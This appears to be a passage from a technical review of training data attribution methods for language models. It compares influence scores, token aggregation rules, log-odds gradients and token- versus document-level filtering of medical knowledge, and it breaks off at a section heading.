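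The two kinds of value can differ even when both are exact. In the toy model with the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the 9 gets 43% of the total retraining-based value but 60% of the in-run value for the first step. Retraining-based values take into account models trained from scratch on very little data, whereas in-run values are calculated at each step from the weights of the full run.

Noise in the reference values also limits agreement. If two independent estimates of the retraining-based values correlate at 0.5, even the true values would correlate with either estimate at only about 0.71. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that random starting weights and batch orders make these estimates unstable for the graph network. When they selected training data for this network, the retraining-based values from the full dataset performed worst among the methods in their main comparison, and they suspect this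 instability was the cause.

A low correlation with such a reference is therefore a weak objection to in-run values. Their worse performance in data selection is a more serious objection, because it doesn't depend on the reference being right. But that result comes from one dataset and a type of model in which Local Shapley can exploit the links between papers.

Wang and colleagues recommend retraining-based values for learning how data contribute to a training procedure in general, which would suit someone buying data for future models. They recommend in-run values for explaining one existing model, which would suit someone dividing that model's revenue.

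### Agreement among post-hoc scores

Post-hoc methods also disagree with one another, so a gap between an in-run value and an influence score need not come from the difference in timing. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models with up to 8 billion weights. The study fine-tuned each model on five tasks and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination. The methods drew on loss gradients, the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or shared words, and none accumulated scores during training.

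They measured agreement in several ways, including the correlation between two methods' complete rankings and how well one method's scores predict which of two documents the other method ranks higher. For the second measure, they drew 2,000 random pairs of documents for each target and fitted a logistic regression with the difference in the first method's scores as the predictor.

Plain gradient dot products and Hessian-corrected scores were almost uncorrelated on average, yet each predicted the other's pairwise choices well. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on the relative importance of individual documents without agreeing on the full ranking. That explanation is hard to accept, because a full ranking is made up of pairwise choices, and they drew the pairs at random.

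The regression suggests a better explanation, because it has one input and no intercept and so can only keep the first method's order or reverse it. Kendall's τ, one of the rank correlations in the paper, is the share of pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. An accuracy of 0.75 therefore implies a τ of about 0.5 or −0.5 for that target. If the average τ is near zero, the two methods must agree for some targets or models and rank documents in nearly the reverse order for others. The method that needs less compute could then replace the other only if a developer knew when to reverse its ranking.

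Agreement between different families of methods was lower. Only pairs of a word-based and an embedding-based method reached an accuracy above 0.65 (a τ of 0.3 in either direction). The pattern was fairly stable across models. When Schoenegger and Roth read some of the top-ranked documents, they found that keyword search often matched repeated phrases in the instructions. Methods based on gradients and internal states tended to group documents by the behaviour they taught. For example, refusals of unsafe requests appeared alongside statements about a model's knowledge cutoff.

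Schoenegger and Roth also warn that someone could try several methods and report only the one that supports the claim they want to make about the influence of certain data. In a dispute over payment, the parties could prevent this by agreeing on the method, the target and the unit of attribution before anyone computes a score.

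## Combining token scores into a document score

Finding which document taught a model a fact requires one score per document, even if the attribution method scores individual tokens. The document's influence is the sum of its token scores, or their mean if the loss is averaged over tokens. Top-k aggregation averages only the k highest token scores in each document.

The choice of rule for combining token scores can reverse a ranking of documents. Suppose document A is a 240-token page that states the fact in five decisive tokens, document B is a 12-token line on a mildly related subject, and document C is a long page that is faintly related to the fact throughout.

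| Document | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Mean of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 240 tokens | five at 4, the rest at 0 | 20 | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| B, 12 tokens | all at 0.5 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| C, 2,000 tokens | all at 0.02 | 40 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The mean ranks B first because 235 irrelevant tokens pull down A's average, even though no token in B scores more than an eighth of A's best. The sum ranks C first only because C is long. Only the average of the top ten token scores ranks A first.

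Summing token scores can also favor long or repetitive passages in real corpora. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched 365 million web passages for the sources of facts in a model with 8 billion weights. When they didn't divide each gradient by its norm, the search often returned long irrelevant passages. Even with that correction, some of the top passages were merely repetitive. For the model's claim that the word "Présent" is English, one highly ranked passage repeated a notice about which languages a web page was available in. Top-k limits this accumulation, but when k is 10, ten repetitions can still supply every score in the sum.

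Top-k has its own length bias, which favors longer texts. If token scores were pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the ten highest would average about 0.3 in a text of 12 tokens, 2.1 in one of 240 and 2.9 in one of 2,000.

### Made-up facts with known sources

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to find out why attribution methods miss the right documents. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that stated it.

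In the first task, each fact is about a new function that always returns the same new token. For instance, f7 returns v7 for every number. Another language model wrote the documents, each roughly 250 tokens long, in seven styles, such as tutorials and test files. The queries use a wording that no document contains, such as "The output of f7(67) is".

The second task teaches rules for sorting objects into two queues, Cedar and Birch, based on one of four properties. For example, a suitcase with a red strap might go to Birch whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. Each document states the rule and gives eight worked cases. The queries use new nouns and new combinations of properties.

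Yu and colleagues varied the number of facts from 25 to 100 and the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50. For the function task, they also made versions with one distractor per document. The distractors for f7 are lines like "The output of g7(45) is v7", where g7 is an unrelated function. These lines copy the query's wording and end in the right answer, but are only about 12 tokens long.

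Recall@N is the share of a fact's N documents that a method ranks in its top N. With 50 facts, a random ranking would score 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. The models mostly learned the facts. Without distractors, accuracy on the function task was 100% with five or more documents per fact, and accuracy on the sorting task rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with 50.

The comparison covered plain gradient dot products and cosine similarity, the influence methods EK-FAC and LoGra, and TracIn with eight checkpoints. It also included SOURCE, which approximates the effect of later training steps, and TrackStar and TRAK, which estimate curvature from the training gradients. The baselines without gradients were BM25 keyword search and RepSim, which compares the model's internal states.

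Most gradient methods did badly with their usual document scores. On the function task with 50 facts, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with fifty, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Part of TRAK's drop comes from compression. The standard version reduces each gradient to 4,000 numbers, while a version that kept about 127,000 fell only from 0.97 to 0.51. No gradient method averaged more than 0.15 with distractors or more than 0.19 on the sorting task.

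Yu and colleagues blame repetition for the decline as N grows, but they kept the number of training steps at about 1,000, so the model saw each document 200 times when there was one per fact and four times when there were fifty. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of more documents from that of fewer passes over each.

### Why a learned token has a small gradient

Let p be the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. The ordinary training loss, called cross-entropy, is −log p. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)). The derivatives of these two losses with respect to p are −1/p and −1/(p(1 − p)), so the first is 1 − p times the second. By the chain rule, the same holds for the gradients with respect to the weights:

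∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log(p/(1 − p)))

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in length. At p = 0.5, the cross-entropy gradient is half as long as the other, and at p = 0.99 it is a hundredth as long.

The log-odds gradient doesn't vanish at the model's output, however certain the model is. A model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. The derivative of the negative log-odds is always −1 for the correct token's raw score, and the derivatives for the other tokens' scores are positive and add up to 1. The gradient with respect to the raw scores therefore has a length between 1 and √2, although it can still shrink during backpropagation to the weights.

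Influence functions use gradients at the final weights, which is a problem when looking for the source of a fact. A document that taught the model its fact well has a small cross-entropy gradient because the model has already learned the fact. In CATT's function task with distractors, the average of 1 − p was below 0.01 for the fact documents and between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors, probably because the model can't predict the random number in each distractor. So cross-entropy shrinks the gradients of the fact documents far more than those of the distractors.

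In-run values should be less affected by this, since they use gradients from the steps when the model was still learning the text. TracIn's checkpoints can come after those steps. Yu and colleagues saved their first checkpoint an eighth of the way through the run, and TracIn averaged only 0.21 on the function task without distractors.

With the log-odds correction, the score measures how well the direction of a document's gradient matches the query's, and depends much less on how much the model has left to learn from the document. It no longer estimates the effect of giving the document slightly more weight in the training loss, because training minimised cross-entropy.

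The idea comes from *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), which used log-odds gradients because they make the training problem resemble logistic regression. TRAK then multiplied each training example's score by 1 − p to return to cross-entropy. For a text of many tokens, p is the average probability over the whole text, so the factor can't correct individual tokens, and Yu and colleagues removed it.

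### Top tokens and log-odds together

With 50 facts, 50 documents per fact and an equal number of distractors, the plain gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01 by default. Averaging only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, and switching to log-odds while keeping all tokens raised it to 0.35. Making both changes raised it to 1.00.

Those four figures come from a single trained model. The averages over different numbers of documents per fact, again with 50 facts, give a fuller picture:

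| Average recall | Cross-entropy, mean | Cross-entropy, sum | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, mean | Log-odds, sum | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product, functions | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Dot product, with distractors | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Dot product, sorting rules | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| EK-FAC, functions | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
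| EK-FAC, with distractors | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| EK-FAC, sorting rules | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Without distractors, the documents in a task have similar lengths, and the change of loss accounts for most of the improvement. Choosing the top ten tokens matters most when distractors are present. Much of the benefit then comes from not dividing by length, since a fact document has about 20 times as many tokens as a distractor. Summing the log-odds scores also avoids dividing by length, and it reaches 0.85 for the dot product and 0.99 for EK-FAC without requiring a choice of k.

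Length differences don't fully explain the gain from top-k. On the sorting task, where lengths barely differ, top-k raised the dot product's recall from 0.22 to 0.31 and EK-FAC's from 0.48 to 0.55.

Six of the gradient methods produce token scores and normally use cross-entropy. The two changes together raised their average recall across all tasks and settings by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (the plain dot product). TrackStar gained little when there were distractors, and its average recall there was only 0.13 after both changes. It divides each document's score by the norm of the document's gradient, and Yu and colleagues suspect, but have not checked, that this favours short documents.

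Yu and colleagues also used position scores to see which tokens scored highest. In one document about a sorting rule, the names of the objects scored highest under cross-entropy, and the document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. Under log-odds, the highest scores shifted to the words "Cedar" and "Birch", and the document rose to 12th. On the function task without distractors, answer tokens were 5 to 11 times as common among the dot product's top ten positions under log-odds as in the documents overall. Under cross-entropy, they appeared there about as often as expected by chance, or less often.

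### Plain word matching

BM25 averaged 1.00 on the function task (0.96 with distractors) and 1.00 on the sorting task, and took only seconds on an ordinary processor. Every function has a unique name that appears in both the query and its documents, and the sorting rules share distinctive property words with their queries. CATT can therefore show that a gradient method misses obvious evidence, but not that gradient methods find anything a keyword search like BM25 would miss.

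Other benchmarks remove this shortcut. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) consistently changed the labels in their training facts so that shared words no longer identified the source, and attribution methods then beat BM25. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier wrote 3,537 fake encyclopedia articles for *DataDignity* with a similar purpose. Some documents in their benchmark stay close to a source's topic but leave out the answer.

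On real training data, the two approaches mostly return different documents. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 documents for each of 100 prompts to the language model OLMo2-1B. BM25 and EK-FAC shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1% for unrelated rankings. BM25 and gradient scores without a curvature correction shared only 1%. This overlap doesn't show which ranking is right.

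Even CATT's labels need careful interpretation. A distractor such as "The output of g7(45) is v7" contains no information about f7, but it trains the model to write v7 after the query's wording. It may therefore influence the answer, and a method that ranks it highly may be correct to do so. Recall@N measures whether a method finds the documents that state a fact. Determining which documents the answer depends on requires retraining without them.

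### Retraining on FTRACE-TREX

FTRACE-TREX is a benchmark of Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts they state. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022) and found that BM25 located the labelled sentences better than gradient methods did. They warned that the partly automatic labels can contain errors.

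Park and colleagues confirmed BM25's lead. But when they retrained a model without the sentences that each method ranked highest, accuracy on the chosen facts fell by 34% for TRAK and 10% for BM25. Removing the labelled sentences lowered it by 12%. They suggest that a model may combine several facts or learn from a pattern. For example, a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean.

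Yu and colleagues repeated this test with mT5-small, a model with 300 million weights, and about 1.56 million training examples. They chose 50 facts that the model had learned during fine-tuning and removed up to 11,522 examples, the number of labelled examples for those facts. Eight models retrained on all the data answered 86% of the 50 facts correctly on average. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after the largest removal:

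| Method used to choose examples | Usual score | Log-odds, all tokens | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | – |
| EK-FAC | 30 | 44 | 46 |
| Gradient dot product | 7 | 22 | 23 |

Using log-odds improved all three methods at every removal size. For TRAK, the only change was dropping the factor 1 − p for the whole example. Removing BM25's selection lowered accuracy by 15 points, although it contained 76% of the labelled examples. Removing every labelled example lowered accuracy by only 9 points. So log-odds scores found data that affected the model's accuracy more than the sentences stating the facts did.

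Keeping only the top ten tokens changed the log-odds results by at most six points in either direction. Each example is a single sentence with one hidden name, and the score uses only the loss on that name, so there are few irrelevant loss terms to dilute the evidence.

With log-odds, removing the examples also lowered accuracy on other facts about the same relations, such as other people's birthplaces, by 8 to 15 points. Accuracy on facts about other relations changed by at most four points. The removed examples therefore weren't specific to the 50 facts, and some of them probably taught the model what kind of answer a question needs.

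### Whether log-odds would help with pretraining data

Evidence from a pretrained model suggests the opposite. Chang and colleagues ran TRAK on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences with their largest model. They measured the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average over queries of 1/r, where r is the rank of the first result that states the fact. TRAK scored 0.001 with log-odds gradients and one factor of 1 − p per sentence. When they applied the factor to each token instead, which turns the log-odds gradients back into cross-entropy gradients, the score rose to 0.122. They also found that the per-sentence factor had little effect, so log-odds gradients without it would presumably have done about as badly.

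The difference may come from which tokens the model is certain of. In ordinary text these are often word endings, punctuation and stock phrases, and log-odds gradients give them as much weight as informative tokens. In CATT, the model saw a small set of documents between 4 and 200 times and became certain of the answers too. On FTRACE-TREX, Yu and colleagues excluded the formatting tokens, which the model predicted almost perfectly, from the loss they used for scoring. That step may be important for anyone using log-odds on other data. However, Chang and colleagues measured how well TRAK finds sentences that state a fact, and the retraining results above show that those sentences aren't necessarily the most influential.

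All of Yu and colleagues' tests use fine-tuning, and each CATT model learned a single task. This training was also unusually destructive, reducing accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 49.5% to between 20% and 34% in the three fine-tuned models they tested. Every CATT query has a one-token answer, so the benchmark doesn't show how to combine scores when the target is a whole paragraph.

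Developers also have no good way to choose k for real data. In CATT, the right documents are known, so different values of k can be compared, and the best k was larger for the sorting rules than for the functions. Without knowing the right documents, a developer would have to guess or run retraining experiments.

### Concentrated evidence and shares of credit

Yu and colleagues treat concentrated scores as a sign of real evidence, whereas the rule in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* marks a sequence as spurious if almost all its influence comes from one or two positions. These practices do not always conflict, since a document with ten equally important tokens easily passes the rule. But a document with one decisive token could rank first under top-k and fail the rule. An error at a single position could produce the same result, especially when k is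 small. Retraining without such documents would show how often their concentrated scores reflect real evidence.

A top-k score is also unsuitable for dividing credit. Under the efficiency axiom, shares must add up to the total that the data achieved, but top-k leaves out most of the tokens. It can even hide harm, since a document with ten token scores of 1 and 200 of −0.1 has a total of −10 but a top-ten average of 1. An owner could also double a payment based on top-k scores by splitting a page in two. If the page has 20 tokens with a score of 4 and each half gets ten of them, both halves have a top-ten average of 4, the same as the whole page.

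## Removing data by source, document or token

Suppose a developer wants a language model that knows no medicine. The training data include a gardening website with a page on foxgloves, and one sentence on that page says the plant yields a drug for heart failure. The developer can drop the whole website, drop only that page, or keep the page and either remove the words about the drug or mask the loss on them.

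| Action | Other text the model loses | What the model can still learn from the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the source | The rest of the website | Nothing |
| Drop the document | The rest of the page | Nothing |
| Mask the loss | None | How its words help to predict the text after it |
| Remove the tokens | None, but later text loses some context | Only that something is missing |

Dropping whole samples, as Wang and colleagues did with those that had negative in-run values, can discard helpful tokens along with harmful ones. The loss is greatest when the unwanted material is thinly spread, as medicine is in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Rathi and Radford found that about 23% of its documents had no medical tokens and 37% had more than 10%, which leaves about 40% with some medical tokens but at most 10%. Their document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical,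 but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Dropping those documents therefore removes about as many unrelated tokens as medical ones, and still misses the medical tokens in other documents.

### Filtering out medicine while keeping biology

Rathi and Radford are ultimately concerned about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. They lacked the resources to train models large enough to show such capabilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and biology as the related subject the models should still know. Their definition of medicine covers symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not public health, psychiatry or animal behaviour. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on FineWeb-Edu, using more text for larger models.

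The token labels came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a language model's internal state as a combination of a few active features from a large set. Many of these features respond to a recognisable subject. For an autoencoder built for Google's Gemma 2 9B, one language model described each of about 16,000 features and another picked out the medical ones. After features with unreliable descriptions were discarded, 600 remained. A token counts as medical if at least two of these features reach four standard deviations above their mean activation on it. The label then spreads to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature is active, and keeps spreading until no more tokens qualify. This is meant to label the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just its last word.

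Running a model with nine billion weights over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so Rathi and Radford trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because the words after "virus" may show whether it infects people or computers. On web text, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.894 out of 1, which combines the share of flagged tokens that are medical with the share of medical tokens that it flags. A document classifier built on the same small models, with labels from Claude Sonnet 4, scored 0.941.

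For the main comparison, they varied each classifier's strictness so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all training tokens. They trained a model with 521 million weights on each version of the data and measured its loss on medical and biological articles. At the same medical loss, the token filter consistently gave a lower biology loss than the document filter.

They also asked how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss as a filtered one. With token removal, the model with 1.8 billion weights did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Compute in this series grows roughly with the square of model size, so the equivalent unfiltered models would have about 22 million and 330 million weights. The smallest model in the main series has 61 million, so the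 factor of 7,000 depends on how the unfiltered loss behaves below that size. The ranking of the two methods doesn't depend on that factor, because token filtering had a stronger effect than document filtering at every size. Both had stronger effects on larger models.

Loss can overstate how much a model has forgotten. A model that never trained to produce medical words will give them low probability, whatever it has learned about them. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this measure favours loss masking, so they also trained the largest models to answer questions.

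The filtered models scored near chance on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The token-filtered models scored lower than the document-filtered one on the US exam and on the medical part of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, but matched it on biology and other subjects. Compared with no filtering, token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine.

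The difference between the filters was clearer when the models wrote answers to common health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 graded. According to the paper's text, token filtering made answers ten times less correct and four times less relevant and coherent, but the figure caption gives factors of up to twenty and three. Document filtering had a milder effect. For example, when asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model gave an answer with contaminated food and the correct bacterium. The document-filtered model's answer included food poisoning but the wrong bacteria, while the answer from the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

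### How much biology does token filtering cost?

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also filtered medicine out of FineWeb-Edu, using document and token filters as baselines for its own method. The document filter removed 20% of tokens, and the token filter removed 15%, or 20% for the largest model. The table shows how much each filter raised the loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with no filtering.

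| Model size | Document filter, medicine | Document filter, biology | Token filter, medicine | Token filter, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 0.49 | 2.39 | 0.80 |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 0.30 | 2.47 | 0.61 |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 0.40 | 2.61 | 0.72 |
| 1.03 billion | 1.27 | 0.44 | 3.04 | 1.01 |

Token filtering did about twice as much damage as document filtering to medicine, but also to biology. With either filter, the damage to medicine was three to four times the damage to biology. This doesn't contradict Rathi and Radford's sweep, because a document filter strict enough to match the token filter on medicine might have damaged biology even more. But the advantage of token filtering does depend on where a developer sets the threshold. A developer who replaces a document filter with a token filter may get a stronger filter instead of a more precise one.

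Neither filter makes medicine hard to relearn. Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned the filtered models on medical papers until their loss on such papers matched that of the unfiltered model. For models with 1.03 billion weights, this took about 100,000 tokens after document filtering and 230,000 after token filtering, which is perhaps a few dozen papers.

### What a masked token still teaches

Masking a token's loss leaves the token as context for later predictions, as with the French words in GPT-2's corpus. If the page on foxgloves continues "so keep the leaves away from children", the model can still learn that the drug is dangerous by using the masked words to predict that phrase. Removing the tokens prevents this but leaves a gap in the text.

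Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning test suggests that a model still learns from words it reads when loss masking keeps it from being trained to predict them. They compared each filter with RMU, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal representations of unwanted text. For models with 1.8 billion weights, fine-tuning to match the unfiltered model took 1.5 times as much medical text after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as much after loss masking, and 13 times as much after token removal. The loss-masked model had presumably kept some knowledge of medical words from reading them, which made the rest easier to learn.

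Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, separated a token's effect as a label from its effect as context. They replaced a tenth of the tokens in a training corpus with wrong ones and trained models in which the wrong token served only as a label, only as context, or as both. Some replacements were random, and others were plausible words that a small language model had chosen to fit the preceding text. Random tokens raised the models' loss on clean text more than plausible ones did when they served as labels, but less when they served as context. This pattern held for three families of models.

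They then tested two remedies for the plausible errors, using exact knowledge of where the errors were. Masking the loss at those positions undid none of the damage. One model did slightly worse than without the mask, perhaps in part because masking also removes a tenth of the training labels. Keeping every loss term and adding a learned mark to the wrong tokens in the input undid about 40% of the damage. So if the harm comes through context, even a perfect detector of bad tokens helps little when the developer uses it only to change the loss.

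Masking preserves context, which is an advantage for some purposes. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes masking the loss on risky text so that the model learns to interpret it and respond safely, but doesn't learn to write it. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) masks the riskiest fraction of tokens across a whole fine-tuning dataset, so samples with little risky content keep almost all their labels, while others lose many.

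Masking also seems sufficient when the aim is to stop a model from reciting private data. *Surprise Masking* (2026) uses a model's own probabilities to find such data. Blocking attention to the selected tokens as well as masking their loss made little difference to extraction or coding performance, though the variant with blocked attention was run only once. The choice of method therefore depends on whether the model must be unable to produce the material or unable to understand it, and token removal fits the second aim better.

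### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model can learn to decline medical questions even when medical tokens have been removed from its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model generalised poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

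They suggest that a model with token removal only has to distinguish words it was trained on from words it wasn't. The document-filtered model was trained on medical words scattered through other pages, which may blur that boundary. Consistent with this, small token-filtered models could distinguish medical from non-medical text but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to train it to treat different medical fields differently.

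### Errors in the labels

The best token classifier's labels differed from the autoencoder's on 11% of tokens. Rathi and Radford tested the effect of errors by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random. Flipping a tenth of them raises the error rate to about 19%. Small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further increases mattered less once the rate was high. Random flips may understate the harm from real errors, because a classifier that consistently misses one disease leaves the model a coherent body of text on that disease.

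A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold to catch nearly all the medical content, but this also removes much harmless text. In models of up to 521 million weights, aggressive filtering raised the loss on other subjects, but its trade-off between removing medical knowledge and keeping other knowledge improved as the models grew. Rathi and Radford attribute this to large models' ability to learn the remaining subjects from less text. Filtering was about ten times less effective when they began it only after 40% of training.

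Token classifiers can learn from coarse or imperfect labels. Rathi and Radford also trained them on labels for whole sentences or documents, giving each token the label of the text around it. The resulting filters were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. In another test, they trained a strong classifier on the labels of a weak one. The strong classifier outperformed the weak one at classifying tokens but did worse at classifying documents.

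### A topic label is not an influence score

Rathi and Radford's classifier estimates whether a token is about medicine, not whether training on it made the model better at medicine. A page on statistics may help a model interpret clinical trials, and another mention of aspirin may teach it nothing if the training data already has many. In the retraining tests on FTRACE-TREX, removing the sentences that stated a set of facts harmed the model's answers less than removing sentences chosen by influence. Rathi and Radford describe their label as a proxy and suggest filtering by attribution scores as future work.

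Their experiments are therefore evidence about which unit to filter when the criterion is topic. They don't show that token influence scores are accurate or would choose better tokens than a topic classifier. With influence scores, a different unit could even work better, because errors in the scores of single tokens may partly cancel when summed over a document.

### The case for coarser units

Document labels are easier to get than token labels. Many already exist, a language model can produce more, and a person can check them by reading the page. Document filtering can also be strong enough. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used it to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model with 6.9 billion weights. According to Rathi and Radford, the model resisted malicious fine-tuning ten times as well as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. It was still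 vulnerable when someone supplied the missing knowledge in the prompt, and filtering by token wouldn't obviously fix that.

In *GRASP*, Min, Chen and Li (2026) point out that data curators keep or remove coherent slices of a corpus, and that the effect of removing a slice isn't the sum of its documents' scores. As with selection by Shapley value, near-copies may all have high scores even though one of them would be enough.

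GRASP predicts the utility of a whole subset S without retraining. In simplified form, the prediction is

Σ aᵢ − λ ‖Σ φᵢ‖², with both sums running over the documents i in S

Here aᵢ is the document's relevance to the target, φᵢ is a short vector that stands in for the direction the document pushes the model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two documents each have a relevance of 1 and λ is 0.1. If both have the vector (1, 0), the squared length of their sum is 4 and the prediction is 1.6. If one has (0, 1) instead, the squared length is 2 and the prediction is 1.8. Their relevance scores add up to 2 in both cases. The penalty resembles the second-order term of an in-run value, but GRASP doesn't divide each pair's interaction between the two documents.

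To keep the computation small, Min and colleagues use only the input to the model's last layer and the gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual next token. They average these over at most the last 32 positions of a text, so the score of a long page depends mostly on how the model handles its ending. The layer's input at those positions does also reflect earlier text.

The predictions were tested by training a model with 50 million weights on many subsets of a 10-billion-token pool of web text. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and actual results, averaged over five sets of test questions.

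| Prediction for a subset | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Sum of BM25 scores | 0.05 |
| Sum of TRAK scores | 0.12 |
| Sum of TracIn scores | 0.17 |
| GRASP, relevance only | 0.09 |
| GRASP, relevance and a penalty for each document's own vector | 0.19 |
| GRASP, with similarities assigned to the wrong pairs | 0.24 |
| GRASP, complete | 0.36 |

GRASP's correlation was twice that of the best rival, but interactions between documents explain only part of this. Adding a penalty on each document's own vector doubled the correlation of relevance alone, even though this method still scores documents separately and sums the scores. Shuffling the similarities between pairs of documents removed the information about which documents overlap, but lowered the correlation by only 0.12, to 0.24. That drop is the best estimate of what the information adds.

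The weights of GRASP's components also need calibration on subsets for which someone has already retrained the model. When Min and colleagues calibrated them on one set of questions, the correlation was 0.42 to 0.47 on that set but only 0.30 to 0.33 on others. Even the lower correlations were better than those of the rival methods, which had no such calibration.

Interactions matter most when a developer removes a lot of data. For one set of science questions, with subsets that kept 20% of the pool, the relevance scores alone had a correlation of −0.29 with the actual results, while GRASP had 0.52. With 80% of the pool, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.49. With 99%, both were 0.21, so the interaction terms didn't help when only a few documents were removed. Summed scores are therefore particularly risky for choosing a small training set from a large pool.

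GRASP took about a quarter of a day to prepare its scores, compared with 2.2 days for TracIn or TRAK, and then evaluated 100,000 subsets in five seconds. Min and colleagues also used it to choose training data for a model with one billion weights. The model's loss on held-out web text was 2.942, compared with 2.964 for random data and 2.955 for second-order in-run values. Its accuracy on the science questions was 34.0%, compared with 32.0% for random data. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, so the lead over random data may be five questions out of 256.

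GRASP makes a strong case against adding up scores, but a weaker one against small units. Tokens interact too, and in the eight-token example the summed values of the three selected tokens greatly overstated the effect of a step on them. A developer could in principle apply the same kind of penalty to a set of tokens, but would have to store hundreds of times as many vectors.

### Matching the score to the action

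In *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) advise developers to score data in the units they plan to change. Scores for broad categories can hide effects that cancel out, and document scores don't add up to the effect of a group. A developer who plans to drop websites should therefore estimate the effect of dropping a website, while one who plans to mask tokens needs token scores.

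Coalson and colleagues (2025) used EK-FAC to trace toxic output to the training data of Pythia-160M. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest influence reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but perplexity, a measure based on the loss, worsened by 21%. Some documents had high scores merely because they shared function words with the toxic text, or because of a few outlier tokens in harmless passages.

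Coalson and colleagues then corrected the scores by subtracting the gradients of non-toxic text and looked for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens. They penalised these tokens, about 2% of the total, during pretraining. Toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to one billion weights, and fluency stayed close to normal. Unlike Rathi and Radford's work, this experiment used measured influence. But penalising a token is a stronger action than leaving it out. Because the experiment changed the score and the action as well as the unit, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from working with tokens.

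Matlin and colleagues add that the larger models were trained on the same text the tokens were selected from, so it isn't clear whether the findings carry over to a new corpus. They also ask whether influence scores would beat a low-compute token classifier like Rathi and Radford's if the compute used to find the tokens were counted.

The paper argues that attribution should yield reusable rules, not just a ranking of one corpus. If influential texts share some property, a developer can test whether selecting for that property improves a new model, and then apply the rule to fresh data without computing more influence scores. The paper reports no experiments of its own, but it says its position would be refuted if rules found through attribution failed to beat selection by perplexity or by a classifier on new text, at equal total compute, including the compute used to find the rules.

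## Choosing and reweighting tokens to improve training

Most research on token selection aims to train a better model on the same text by giving some tokens more weight in the loss than others, whereas capability filters deliberately make a model worse at something. Some methods weight tokens by gradient dot products, while others use simpler proxies, such as the loss on a token or the probability the model gives it.

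### Loss gaps as a stand-in for influence

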